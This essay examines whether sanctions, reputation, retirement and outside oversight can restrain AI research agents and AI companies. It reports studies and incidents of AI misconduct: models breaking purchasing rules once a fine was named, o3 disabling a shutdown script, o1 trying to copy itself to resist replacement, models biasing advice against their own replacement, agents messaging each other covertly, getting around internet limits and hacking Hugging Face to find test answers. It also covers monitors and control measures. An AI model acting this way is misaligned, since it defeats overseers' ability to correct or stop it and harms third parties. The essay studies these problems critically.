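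Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants for a company. The law required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the law saved $2,400. When the instructions stated the requirement but no penalty, ten of the 12 models always obeyed. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, and seven models obeyed less often. Compliance fell sharply in two of them, from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B.

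The fine was too small to meet the deterrence condition, since even a 50% chance of an audit would have made the expected fine $1,200, half the saving. Mentioning the fine also did harm, because some models seem to have stopped treating the rule as binding and started treating the fine as a price. People can react in the same way. In a study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. An institution that regulates research AI might therefore do better to state a plain prohibition than to publish a weak penalty.

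Other experiments give little reason to expect punishment to work on AI agents as it does on people. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose content for online forums and earned points for it. After losing points for a removed post, they chose harmful content 63.3% of the time in the next round, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. Part of the difference may arise because the agents that choose the most harmful content also have the most posts removed. In a tournament of ten agents, nine would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so those nine weren't pursuing points well.

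Several researchers have used the public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. People usually contribute more when they can pay to punish one another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish instead lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared. Two others never used it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, so the agents apparently weren't retaliating. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose between a group with punishments and rewards and one without. Models trained to reason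 through problems tended to take from the pot without contributing.

One experiment found what looks like concern for reputation. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people punished wrongdoers less often when nobody could see them. The difference was 16%, which the paper attributes to reputational motives. But the agents varied as people do only when they were given descriptions of individual personalities; without those descriptions, they punished every time.

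None of this establishes what an agent wants. An AI system that behaves better when others are watching may be imitating the people in its training data. The purchasing assistants may have weighed the fine because the company would have paid it and they had been instructed to save the company money. An experimenter could test this by keeping the fine the same but varying who bears it, for example by taking either money from the company or computing time from the agent. If only the company's loss changed the agent's choices, that would suggest the agent was acting on the company's behalf.

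An institution may not need to know the motive if the behaviour is reliable, but so far it isn't. Okamoto and colleagues found that compliance across all their conditions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and developers' descriptions of the training didn't predict how often a model would comply. These experiments also involved shopping, games and forum posts, and mostly used models less capable than today's best. Nobody seems to have tested whether a threatened loss of reputation makes an AI system less likely to fake a scientific result.

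### The responsibility gap

If sanctions on AI systems are unreliable, institutions have to sanction a person or an organisation instead, and they must know which one. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) warn in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, that this may be unclear. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* calls this a "responsibility gap". When an AI system causes harm through an error, a bias or invented information, there may be no clearly responsible human, and the danger is greatest in fields such as medicine.

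The essay proposes that research teams appoint someone as AI guarantor or validator, to oversee the AI system's contributions and take responsibility for them. Some decisions, such as who gets funding and what a journal publishes, might need strict limits on automation. A guarantor would restore the missing term in the deterrence condition, because a person has a career to lose. But the role could easily go to someone junior who lacks the authority to stop the work. Jin et al.'s results suggest that colleagues would readily blame that person and spare the senior scientist. Making the senior scientist the guarantor and letting others do the checking would be safer.

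Calling software "autonomous" can help people avoid blame. An article on AIhub argues that describing software as if it were a moral agent deflects responsibility from the people behind it. It adds that the law is moving in the wrong direction, since the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

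*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* also warns that automation could eliminate entry-level research jobs and erode the skill and courage people need to challenge an AI system or report misconduct. Junior researchers have been important in exposing fraud. In 2011 three of them reported Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist who had invented the data for dozens of papers. They had worked closely enough with him to become suspicious of his results. If AI agents had been doing their work, someone would have had to design them to notice the same signs and give them a way to report Stapel to someone else.

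## Limited careers and mortality

Charles Glueck was still doing research 27 years after NIH censured him, but every scientist's career eventually ends. This limit restrains even people whom no colleague or committee could, in three separate ways.

When scientists retire or die, their influence lapses and old ideas lose their defenders. Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, wrote that new truths win acceptance more because their opponents die than because they change their minds. Long training and a short working life also limit how much one person can do. A biologist who gets her own laboratory at 40 and gives it up at 70 has 30 years to use it, however ambitious she is.

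### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They came from an elite of 12,935, about 5% of the profession, who qualified through large grants, major prizes, many citations or similar criteria. The median age at death was 61, and about two in five of the deaths were sudden.

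To define a field, the researchers started with a paper from the last five years of a scientist's life that listed the scientist as last author, the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Software from the US National Library of Medicine then found other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. The search didn't use citations or collaborations, so it didn't favour the scientist's friends. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had a paper on how yeast forms spores that yielded a field of 72 related papers (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015, an earlier version of the study). The 452 scientists had 3,076 of these small fields between them.

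Fields grow and shrink for many reasons, so the researchers needed a comparison for each one. They searched the same journal and year for papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, of similar age, with similar numbers of co-authors and citations. Herskowitz's paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. Together, the matches for all the fields supplied 31,142 comparison fields. The two groups of fields had followed similar trends before the deaths.

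The table shows how each field changed after the death, relative to its comparison fields. Outsiders here are scientists who had never written a paper with the person who died.

| Group | Papers in the field | NIH grants behind those papers |
|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Outsiders | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| Everyone | +5.2% | +4.7% |

The changes for everyone together are small enough to be due to chance. Within five years, though, the outsiders' extra papers had made up for those the collaborators no longer wrote. The 8.6% figure appears in both the working paper and the published article. It comes from a coefficient β of 0.082 in the statistical model, converted to a percentage change by the formula 100 × (e^β − 1).

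The 8.6% rise is also relative. Activity declined in both groups of fields, but outsiders' output declined less where a leading scientist had died. For example, a 10% fall in those fields and a 17.1% fall in the comparison fields would give a relative rise of 8.6% (0.900 / 0.829 = 1.086). The absolute effect is modest. Outsiders published about 3.3 papers a year in an average field, so an 8.6% rise adds one paper every three or four years. Each scientist had about seven fields, so the total is roughly two extra papers a year per scientist.

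The extra papers were unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the field before. These newcomers took up the field's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and they mostly did not cite its earlier papers.

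### How outsiders had been kept out

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their positions to block rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel and only three had edited a journal. The researchers concluded that the scientists' mere presence had deterred outsiders, who expected to compete with the leading authority and so chose other subjects.

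The pattern of entry fits this explanation. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in fields where the scientist who died had been in the more cited half of the 452 and their living counterparts. In the other fields, they rose by about 4%, which could be chance. Former collaborators also seem to have kept some outsiders away after the death. Outsiders entered less where those collaborators sat on NIH panels, and where the field's researchers worked mostly with one another. These are correlations, and several are imprecise.

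The study is better evidence that scientists' influence lapses than that old scientists cling to old ideas. Azoulay and colleagues note that direct tests have given little support to the belief that established scientists accept major new theories more slowly than novices. The newcomers had moved from other fields and published less there, so their total output did not rise. Deaths at younger ages accounted for most of the effect. It was small and uncertain for older scientists, so an ordinary retirement may change a field much less than an early death. Fields that depend on expensive shared equipment may also behave differently, because insiders are more likely to inherit the equipment.

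The study counted papers, grants and citations, which indicate how active a field is but do not measure safety. A newcomer might notice a hazard that an established group had stopped seeing, or might not know a precaution that the group had learned from an accident. Turnover destroys knowledge as well. In *Lost voices*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder (2015) writes that when a scientist dies early, colleagues also lose the science that person would have done.

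One round of turnover also does not open a field permanently. The newcomers were disproportionately likely to become eminent themselves, and Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

### The last years of a career

A known end date limits ambition, since a scientist who must retire in two years has little reason to start building a research empire that would take twenty. But it also makes reputation a weaker check, because someone near the end of a career has less to lose by damaging it.

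Suppose that colleagues' trust is worth 1 unit a year to a scientist. She could fake a result for a single gain of 3 units, but her colleagues would find out within the year and never trust her again. She would lose 20 units if she had 20 working years left, but only 2 if she had two years left, in which case faking the result would leave her better off.

A scientist's incentive to cheat near the end of her career can spread to earlier years. If her colleagues work out that she will cheat in her last three years, they will stop trusting her when those years begin. She then has nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, so she will cheat then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

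Real careers rarely unravel in this way, partly because scientists care about their students and what people will think of them after they retire. Another reason is that few people know exactly when their careers will end. If a career continues from each year to the next with probability *p*, the expected number of further years is

p / (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.9, the scientist can always expect nine more years of trust, so faking a result for a gain of 3 is never worthwhile. It would become worthwhile if *p* fell below 0.75. The scientist never knows which year will be the last, so the backward reasoning has no known final year to start from.

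Delayed rewards would also help. If the scientist's employer promised her a payment of more than 3, held it until several years after she retired, and cancelled it if anyone found fraud, she would have a reason to be honest even in her final year. Azoulay and colleagues mention emeritus awards as a way to persuade senior scientists to wind down their laboratories, and a university could make these awards subject to cancellation for fraud too.

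### What retirement means for a model

Developers often retire an AI model within two years of releasing it, mainly to save money. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Haggstrom quotes in *On model weight preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Retiring a model does not require deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a report with the weights. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers.

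Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives several reasons for caution about retirement, including the loss to users and researchers and possible risks to safety and model welfare. Anthropic normally withdraws retired models from public use, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Opus 3 stayed available to paying users and got a newsletter of weekly essays. By contrast, *Perish and publish*, a study of biomedical papers that appeared after an author's death, found that most such authors virtually stopped publishing within a year or two.

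Retiring a model reproduces the loss of old ideas' defenders better than it reproduces mortality's other two effects, but how well it does so depends on the successor. A retired model no longer produces arguments for its theories, but its successor may have been trained on its papers and outputs and given its notes. Suppose each new model shares 90% of the previous one's judgments about which hypotheses are worth testing. After five replacements, about 59% of the original judgments would remain (0.9⁵). With a new model every 18 months, that would take seven and a half years, which is short compared with a human career. Frequent retirement could therefore renew a field faster than death does, provided that successors differ from the models they replace. An examiner could check this by giving the old and new models the same evidence and comparing the experiments they propose.

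Retiring an AI model does little by itself to end its influence. The budget, data, laboratory accounts and reputation usually belong to the operator, who can transfer them to the next model immediately. Some proposals would make influence last even longer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests certificates that would give their holders a share of any later reward for a theoretical idea, perhaps decades after an AI system produced it. This would encourage basic research, but an operator with many certificates could use the rewards from retired systems' work to finance new systems. Human science has a partial safeguard against automatic succession, since a university needs the NIH's approval to replace an NIH-funded principal investigator who dies. A funder could likewise require a new application whenever an operator changed the model.

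The limit on how much one researcher can do almost completely disappears for research AI. A new copy of a model needs no further training, and an operator can run a thousand copies at once. Even if each copy worked at the pace of one human scientist, together they would do 1,500 years of work in 18 months, equal to 50 careers of 30 years.

Nobody can question a dead scientist about a suspect result. Keeping a retired model's weights has a clear advantage here, because an auditor could restart the model, give it the same data and see whether it made the same mistake. But an operator could restart it too, so somebody has to decide who may bring a model back and for what purpose. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can fully retire the model, because other people have copies.

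### One model in every laboratory

An eminent biologist can discourage outsiders from entering a handful of small fields. Copies of a popular AI model could work in hundreds of fields at once and discourage outsiders without intimidating them. A newcomer with an unusual approach might expect the copies to publish all the easy results before she had built her apparatus, and AI reviewers with the same blind spots to judge her paper.

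Tomašev and colleagues warn that research AI built on language models could produce a monoculture of ideas and citations, with the models repeatedly citing the same papers. They acknowledge that human science has this problem too, because cautious funders favour proposals that don't challenge accepted views. They think the risk is lower in well-established fields, provided researchers recognise the assumptions and exceptions. They also think nobody yet knows how serious the risk is overall.

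Retiring the dominant model would not necessarily give outsiders a chance. In the study of early deaths, close collaborators could apparently keep a field closed after its leader died. A successor from the same developer, trained partly on the old model's papers, may be closer to it than any collaborator was to Herskowitz. If operators all switched to the successor on the same day, the field would gain few new ideas.

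Funders could adapt some of the remedies that Azoulay and colleagues mention for human science, including a cap on the money one laboratory can receive and extra credit for first-time applicants. For research AI, the cap would limit the share of a field's computing time that goes to models from one developer, counting successors and lightly modified versions together. Extra credit would go to groups using different models or none. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want markets for scientific ideas to reward research that departs from the consensus, though they note that funders must still be able to drop directions that aren't working. These measures would have some of the same effects as mortality, but they would hinder research if the dominant model were better than the alternatives.

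### How models respond to replacement

Scientists sometimes resist retirement, and some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model encountered a script that would shut it down while it was working on a task. It rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow it. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. Palisade later made the instruction clearer, which reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it. Models resisted more when told that they would never run again.

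Another test is closer to what happens when a new model replaces an old one. Experimenters gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced. In about 2% of trials, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement.

Research AI might resist more subtly, by giving biased advice. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that asks a model whether an organisation should upgrade its software. The model is the current system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. It shows bias if it invents drawbacks of switching when it is the current system, then dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the replacement. An operator who asked a research AI to evaluate its successor could run the same check by swapping the roles.

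Training can make this behaviour stronger. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 new situations. In one, a model acted as a help-desk assistant while a university moved its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that it remain available during the move because of what it had learned about the problems so far. It neither refused the request nor lied. A professor who wanted to postpone retirement might make much the same argument.

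These results are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the experimenters designed the situations to bring out self-preservation, several of the models are now old, and none was running a real research programme. A model's words can also mislead. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), extended prompts drew more self-preservation language from 10 of 12 models, and constrained prompts reduced it in most. The paper attributes such language to the large amount of human writing about survival, not to a wish to live. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process*, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6 was "generally neutral" about its own retirement in a pilot interview, though it asked for more support for users attached to particular models. What a model says in an interview may differ from what it would do in the middle of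 a task.

Keeping a model's weights might make it less likely to resist shutdown, since Palisade saw more resistance when the shutdown was permanent. But *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a request for backups or copies as resistance, so a developer who promises backups may be agreeing in advance to what a resisting model would request. A backup is harmless if it stays in storage, but less so if the model can arrange to be restored.

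*Existential Indifference* argues instead for training models not to mind ending, and predicts that such models would neither resist shutdown nor favour themselves over a replacement. Retirement would then be easier to carry out but wouldn't work as a threat, because a model that doesn't mind ending has nothing to lose under the deterrence condition. For a system that may need to be stopped at short notice, reliable shutdown seems more important than a threat that might not have worked anyway.

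### Fixed terms for agents

An agent can have a much shorter life than a model, because an operator can start it for one task and delete it afterwards. If the agent leaves nothing behind, it can't build up influence from one task to the next. But it also has no future trust to lose, so any incentive to behave well has to come from the task itself or from the operator, who will still be there when somebody discovers a fake result. The operator's stake could stay locked for several years after the agent is deleted, like the delayed payment to a retiring scientist.

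Deleting an agent's memory also works only if the agent can't store information somewhere else. It might leave notes in shared files, code comments or the text of its papers, where the next agent would find them. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Deleting all of an agent's memory also wastes work, since a new agent might repeat an experiment that failed because of a contaminated chemical. An operator could keep the full record for auditors and pass on only a short handover note that a person had checked.

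Longer projects need agents that last for months, but these agents could have fixed terms. A funder could end the term on a set date or after a set number of experiments, whichever came first, and make the operator apply again. The funder could also require a model from a different developer to review the project before it continued, so that a successor didn't simply approve its predecessor's plans.

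The funder would still have to decide whether to tell the agent when its term ends. If the agent values future access, an unpredictable end date gives it a reason to behave well throughout, as in the example of the scientist. But an agent that might run for years has more reason to make plans that depend on continuing to run. For work with dangerous materials, a short term with a known end date is probably safer, with the penalties for misconduct falling on the operator.

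## Research inside AI companies

A funder can enforce a fixed term on a research AI because the operator needs more money when the term ends. AI companies that use AI to do AI research mostly pay for the work themselves, so no funder can do this to them. Most other checks don't apply to them either, because each covers only research with a particular feature, such as federal money or human subjects.

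### What triggers each check

Public money triggers more checks on research than anything else. An American university that accepts an NIH grant also accepts biosafety review, rules on research misconduct and the 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. A company that spends its investors' and customers' money takes on none of these duties. Investors can refuse to fund a company, but they judge whether it will make money and don't review each experiment.

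Ethics review applies to research with human subjects. Training a model or asking an agent to write faster training code normally involves none. Companies experiment on people when they show different users different versions of a product, but the Common Rule mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or pays for. In 2014 researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment in which the company had altered the emotional content of almost 700,000 users' news feeds. Cornell's review board had decided that it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal later pointed out that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

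Biosafety committees review work with hazardous organisms, so they don't usually cover AI research, which is done on computers. The 2026 federal policy also exempts most purely computational work. When OpenAI used Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to make proteins, any biosafety duties applied to the experiments there, not to the research that had produced GPT-5.

Peer review begins when someone submits a paper. Many company scientists submit papers, but their employer can keep a finding secret or publish it on its own website.

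Other laws still apply, including those against computer crime, and some governments now regulate the most capable AI models. But these newer rules concentrate on models that companies release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages risk under Californian and European law, applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use of models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. A research AI may do its most important work before it is released, or may never be released. OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

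Company researchers also have reputations and consciences, so Fisher's point about employees who refuse applies to them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew much attention but didn't stop any research. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to object to it.

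### How much of the research is automated

Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but didn't operate with full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

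Anthropic produced these figures itself. There is no standard method for doing so, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI. Some outside evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was unsure of that share too. It found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and had not handed over whole projects.

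About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The company says an automatic monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system examines the records afterwards. The first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion or more that Anthropic analysed from that month. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and passes about 50 of those to people. This implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people review about one in every one to two million.

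The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, someone would have to plant bad actions and count how many the monitor missed, as researchers have done with errors in manuscripts. Employees also supervise agents as part of their ordinary work, so people read more transcripts than those 50.

This supervision still slows the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. Nobody designed this delay as a safety measure, and the company has a commercial reason to reduce it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of that code as the new bottleneck. A company that removes the bottleneck to save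 time may also remove a check that it never listed among its safety measures.

OpenAI says it reached a similar stage in September. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

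OpenAI didn't need a journal to publish its mathematical work. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

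Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a much smaller set, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Giving 722 manuscripts the same attention would be much harder. If an expert needed 20 hours for each, they would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Lean saves much of that effort, but only where a formal proof exists, and someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI accepted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covered about ten earlier attempts, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

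A false theorem posted on a website does little damage, and mathematicians can take their time checking it. But a developer could publish a dangerous finding the same way, without a referee seeing it first.

### Ten days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the security test they were taking. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on Thursday 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection to earlier that week. But *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) cites a newspaper account in which Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection nearer 11 July.

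OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security alert on 19 July that led staff, on 20 July, to connect the agents to the break-in. The company made its involvement public the next day. Hugging Face had noticed the attack within a week, while OpenAI took ten days to notice that something was wrong and eleven to understand what it was. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly.

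The delay is longer if measured from the first signs of trouble. Unauthorised internet access began on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which was allowed. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance, and they let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

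Better monitoring software would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the people who saw the warning signs were not the people who could stop the tests. Federally funded biologists who suspect that their work has become dangerous gain-of-function research have to halt it and tell their funder within a day, but OpenAI's team had no funder to tell.

Software can also do a lot in ten days. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions in the attack, or about 3,500 a day. Most failed, but one human intruder could have attempted far fewer. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, its agents would make more than 320 million decisions in ten days.

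The case is extreme in some ways. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and the tests rewarded them for finding weaknesses. Agents doing ordinary research would have less reason to attack anyone. But a company testing a model for dangerous abilities should be watching for trouble, so slow detection here is not reassuring about work that is watched less closely.

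### Pauses and safety cases

After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

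Pauses like these are expensive, and they show that a company will sometimes stop itself even when no law requires it to. But the same executives decide when to start a pause and when the new safeguards are good enough to end it, and they don't need any outsider's agreement.

Written policies bind a company only slightly more, and a company is most likely to withdraw a safety promise when keeping it would hurt the business most. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers had all set conditions for halting development if they couldn't manage the risks, and that all three could revise their policies. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no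 longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In September OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before each frontier training run, which trains a model at the limit of current abilities. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. They reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to show why the system is safe, not just wait for someone to find a danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development as well as deployment.

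A case made before training is harder to support than one made before deployment, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and the strength of its containment. The forecasts may be wrong, and the containment may fail, as OpenAI's did.

A safety case could still have helped in July if it had listed its assumptions, including that agents could not reach the internet or exchange messages without permission. The observations in late May would have shown that this assumption was false, and a rule could have suspended the tests until someone repaired the case. Without such a rule, staff can file a safety case and never revisit it.

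The proposal's effect also depends on who judges the case. If the company's own executives do, the proposal adds useful discipline to a decision they already make. It becomes prior approval, like an ethics committee's, only if someone else can reject the case and the law stops the company from going ahead after a rejection.

### Outsiders with limited access

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees get. They could notice things that outside readers of a published report would miss. But the company invites them, and the pledge does not let them stop a training run. They could threaten to leave and explain why in public, which would embarrass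 the company but might also end their access.

METR's recent study of the pace of Anthropic's research shows how much depends on the terms evaluators work under. METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic could censor non-public information in the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that the details could help other developers. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The study began a month before Amodei's proposal, so the embedded evaluators may get better terms, but the conflict between openness and trade secrets will remain.

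OpenAI instead limited the period under review. It asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in May and most of the final week, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI described both in its own report, but the public has only the company's account of them.

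An independent evaluator may have no power over the company it evaluates. METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but recommended better surveys of how employees use the models, with larger samples. Anthropic was free to ignore this advice.

Of these substitutes, only an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits, which begins in 2028, has the force of law. Developers covered by the law can't refuse the audits. But an audit reviews what a company has already done. A fault that began at a random time would go on for an average of six months before the next audit, and the audit itself would stop nothing unless a regulator or court acted on it. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors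 will also have the same reason to please customers as commercial ethics boards.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also said he would name someone to oversee it. That person could criticise a company for breaking its commitments, but the accord alone gives no power to stop the company's research.

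### Company reviewers and university committees

University committees are not fully independent either. The university appoints the members, employs most of them and benefits from the grants their approval makes possible. So dismissing a company's internal reviewers merely because they work there would be unfair. The table compares the arrangements by what happens when somebody objects.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | Independence from the developer or university | If the institution ignores a refusal |
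|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | The board | Partial, with at least one outside member | Government can suspend funding |
| Internal pause | Company leaders | None | No outside penalty |
| Safety case before training | Whoever has the power to reject it | Depends on who judges it | No penalty unless a law adds one |
| Embedded evaluators | Company leaders | Partial, since the company controls access | Bad publicity |
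| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Company leaders, or a regulator or court with the power | Required by law | Refusing the audit breaks the law, but an audit is not a veto |
| White House accord | Company leaders | Partial, through an external auditor | Bad publicity |

Companies have standing bodies that review risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and to a committee of its board. Google DeepMind has several internal councils. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said it would take its findings to the advisory group and the board committee.

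The main difference between universities and companies is that a university's leaders can't overrule a refusal by its ethics board, and regulators can suspend the university's research, as they did at Johns Hopkins. A company could copy the first safeguard by adding outside members to its review body and giving up the right to overrule the body's decisions. It couldn't create the second itself, because that requires an outside regulator.

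Developers have a reasonable case for internal review. Their staff understand the systems better than anyone else, and can examine unreleased models without giving attackers or competitors a chance to steal them. Internal monitoring is also faster, since Anthropic's monitor usually checks an action within seconds, while a committee of outside experts might take a month to meet. A company that stops alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is one reason Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have argued that companies will pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta prefers to rely on independent evaluators and advisers, and Amodei wants government regulation, which Trump has rejected.

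Critics answer that companies have already failed to notice serious problems, and that outsiders often learn of such problems only when the companies choose to disclose them. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the July break-in a failure of control, because a contained model could not have done what the agents did. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in a statement for OpenAI's announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

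The developers' argument about speed is strong for decisions that software has to make in seconds, but much weaker for the decision to begin a large training run, which a company plans far enough ahead that an outside body would have time to review it. Secrecy is a harder problem, but other regulators already handle it. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, sees drug companies' unpublished trial data and manufacturing details, and can refuse to approve a drug without disclosing them to competitors.
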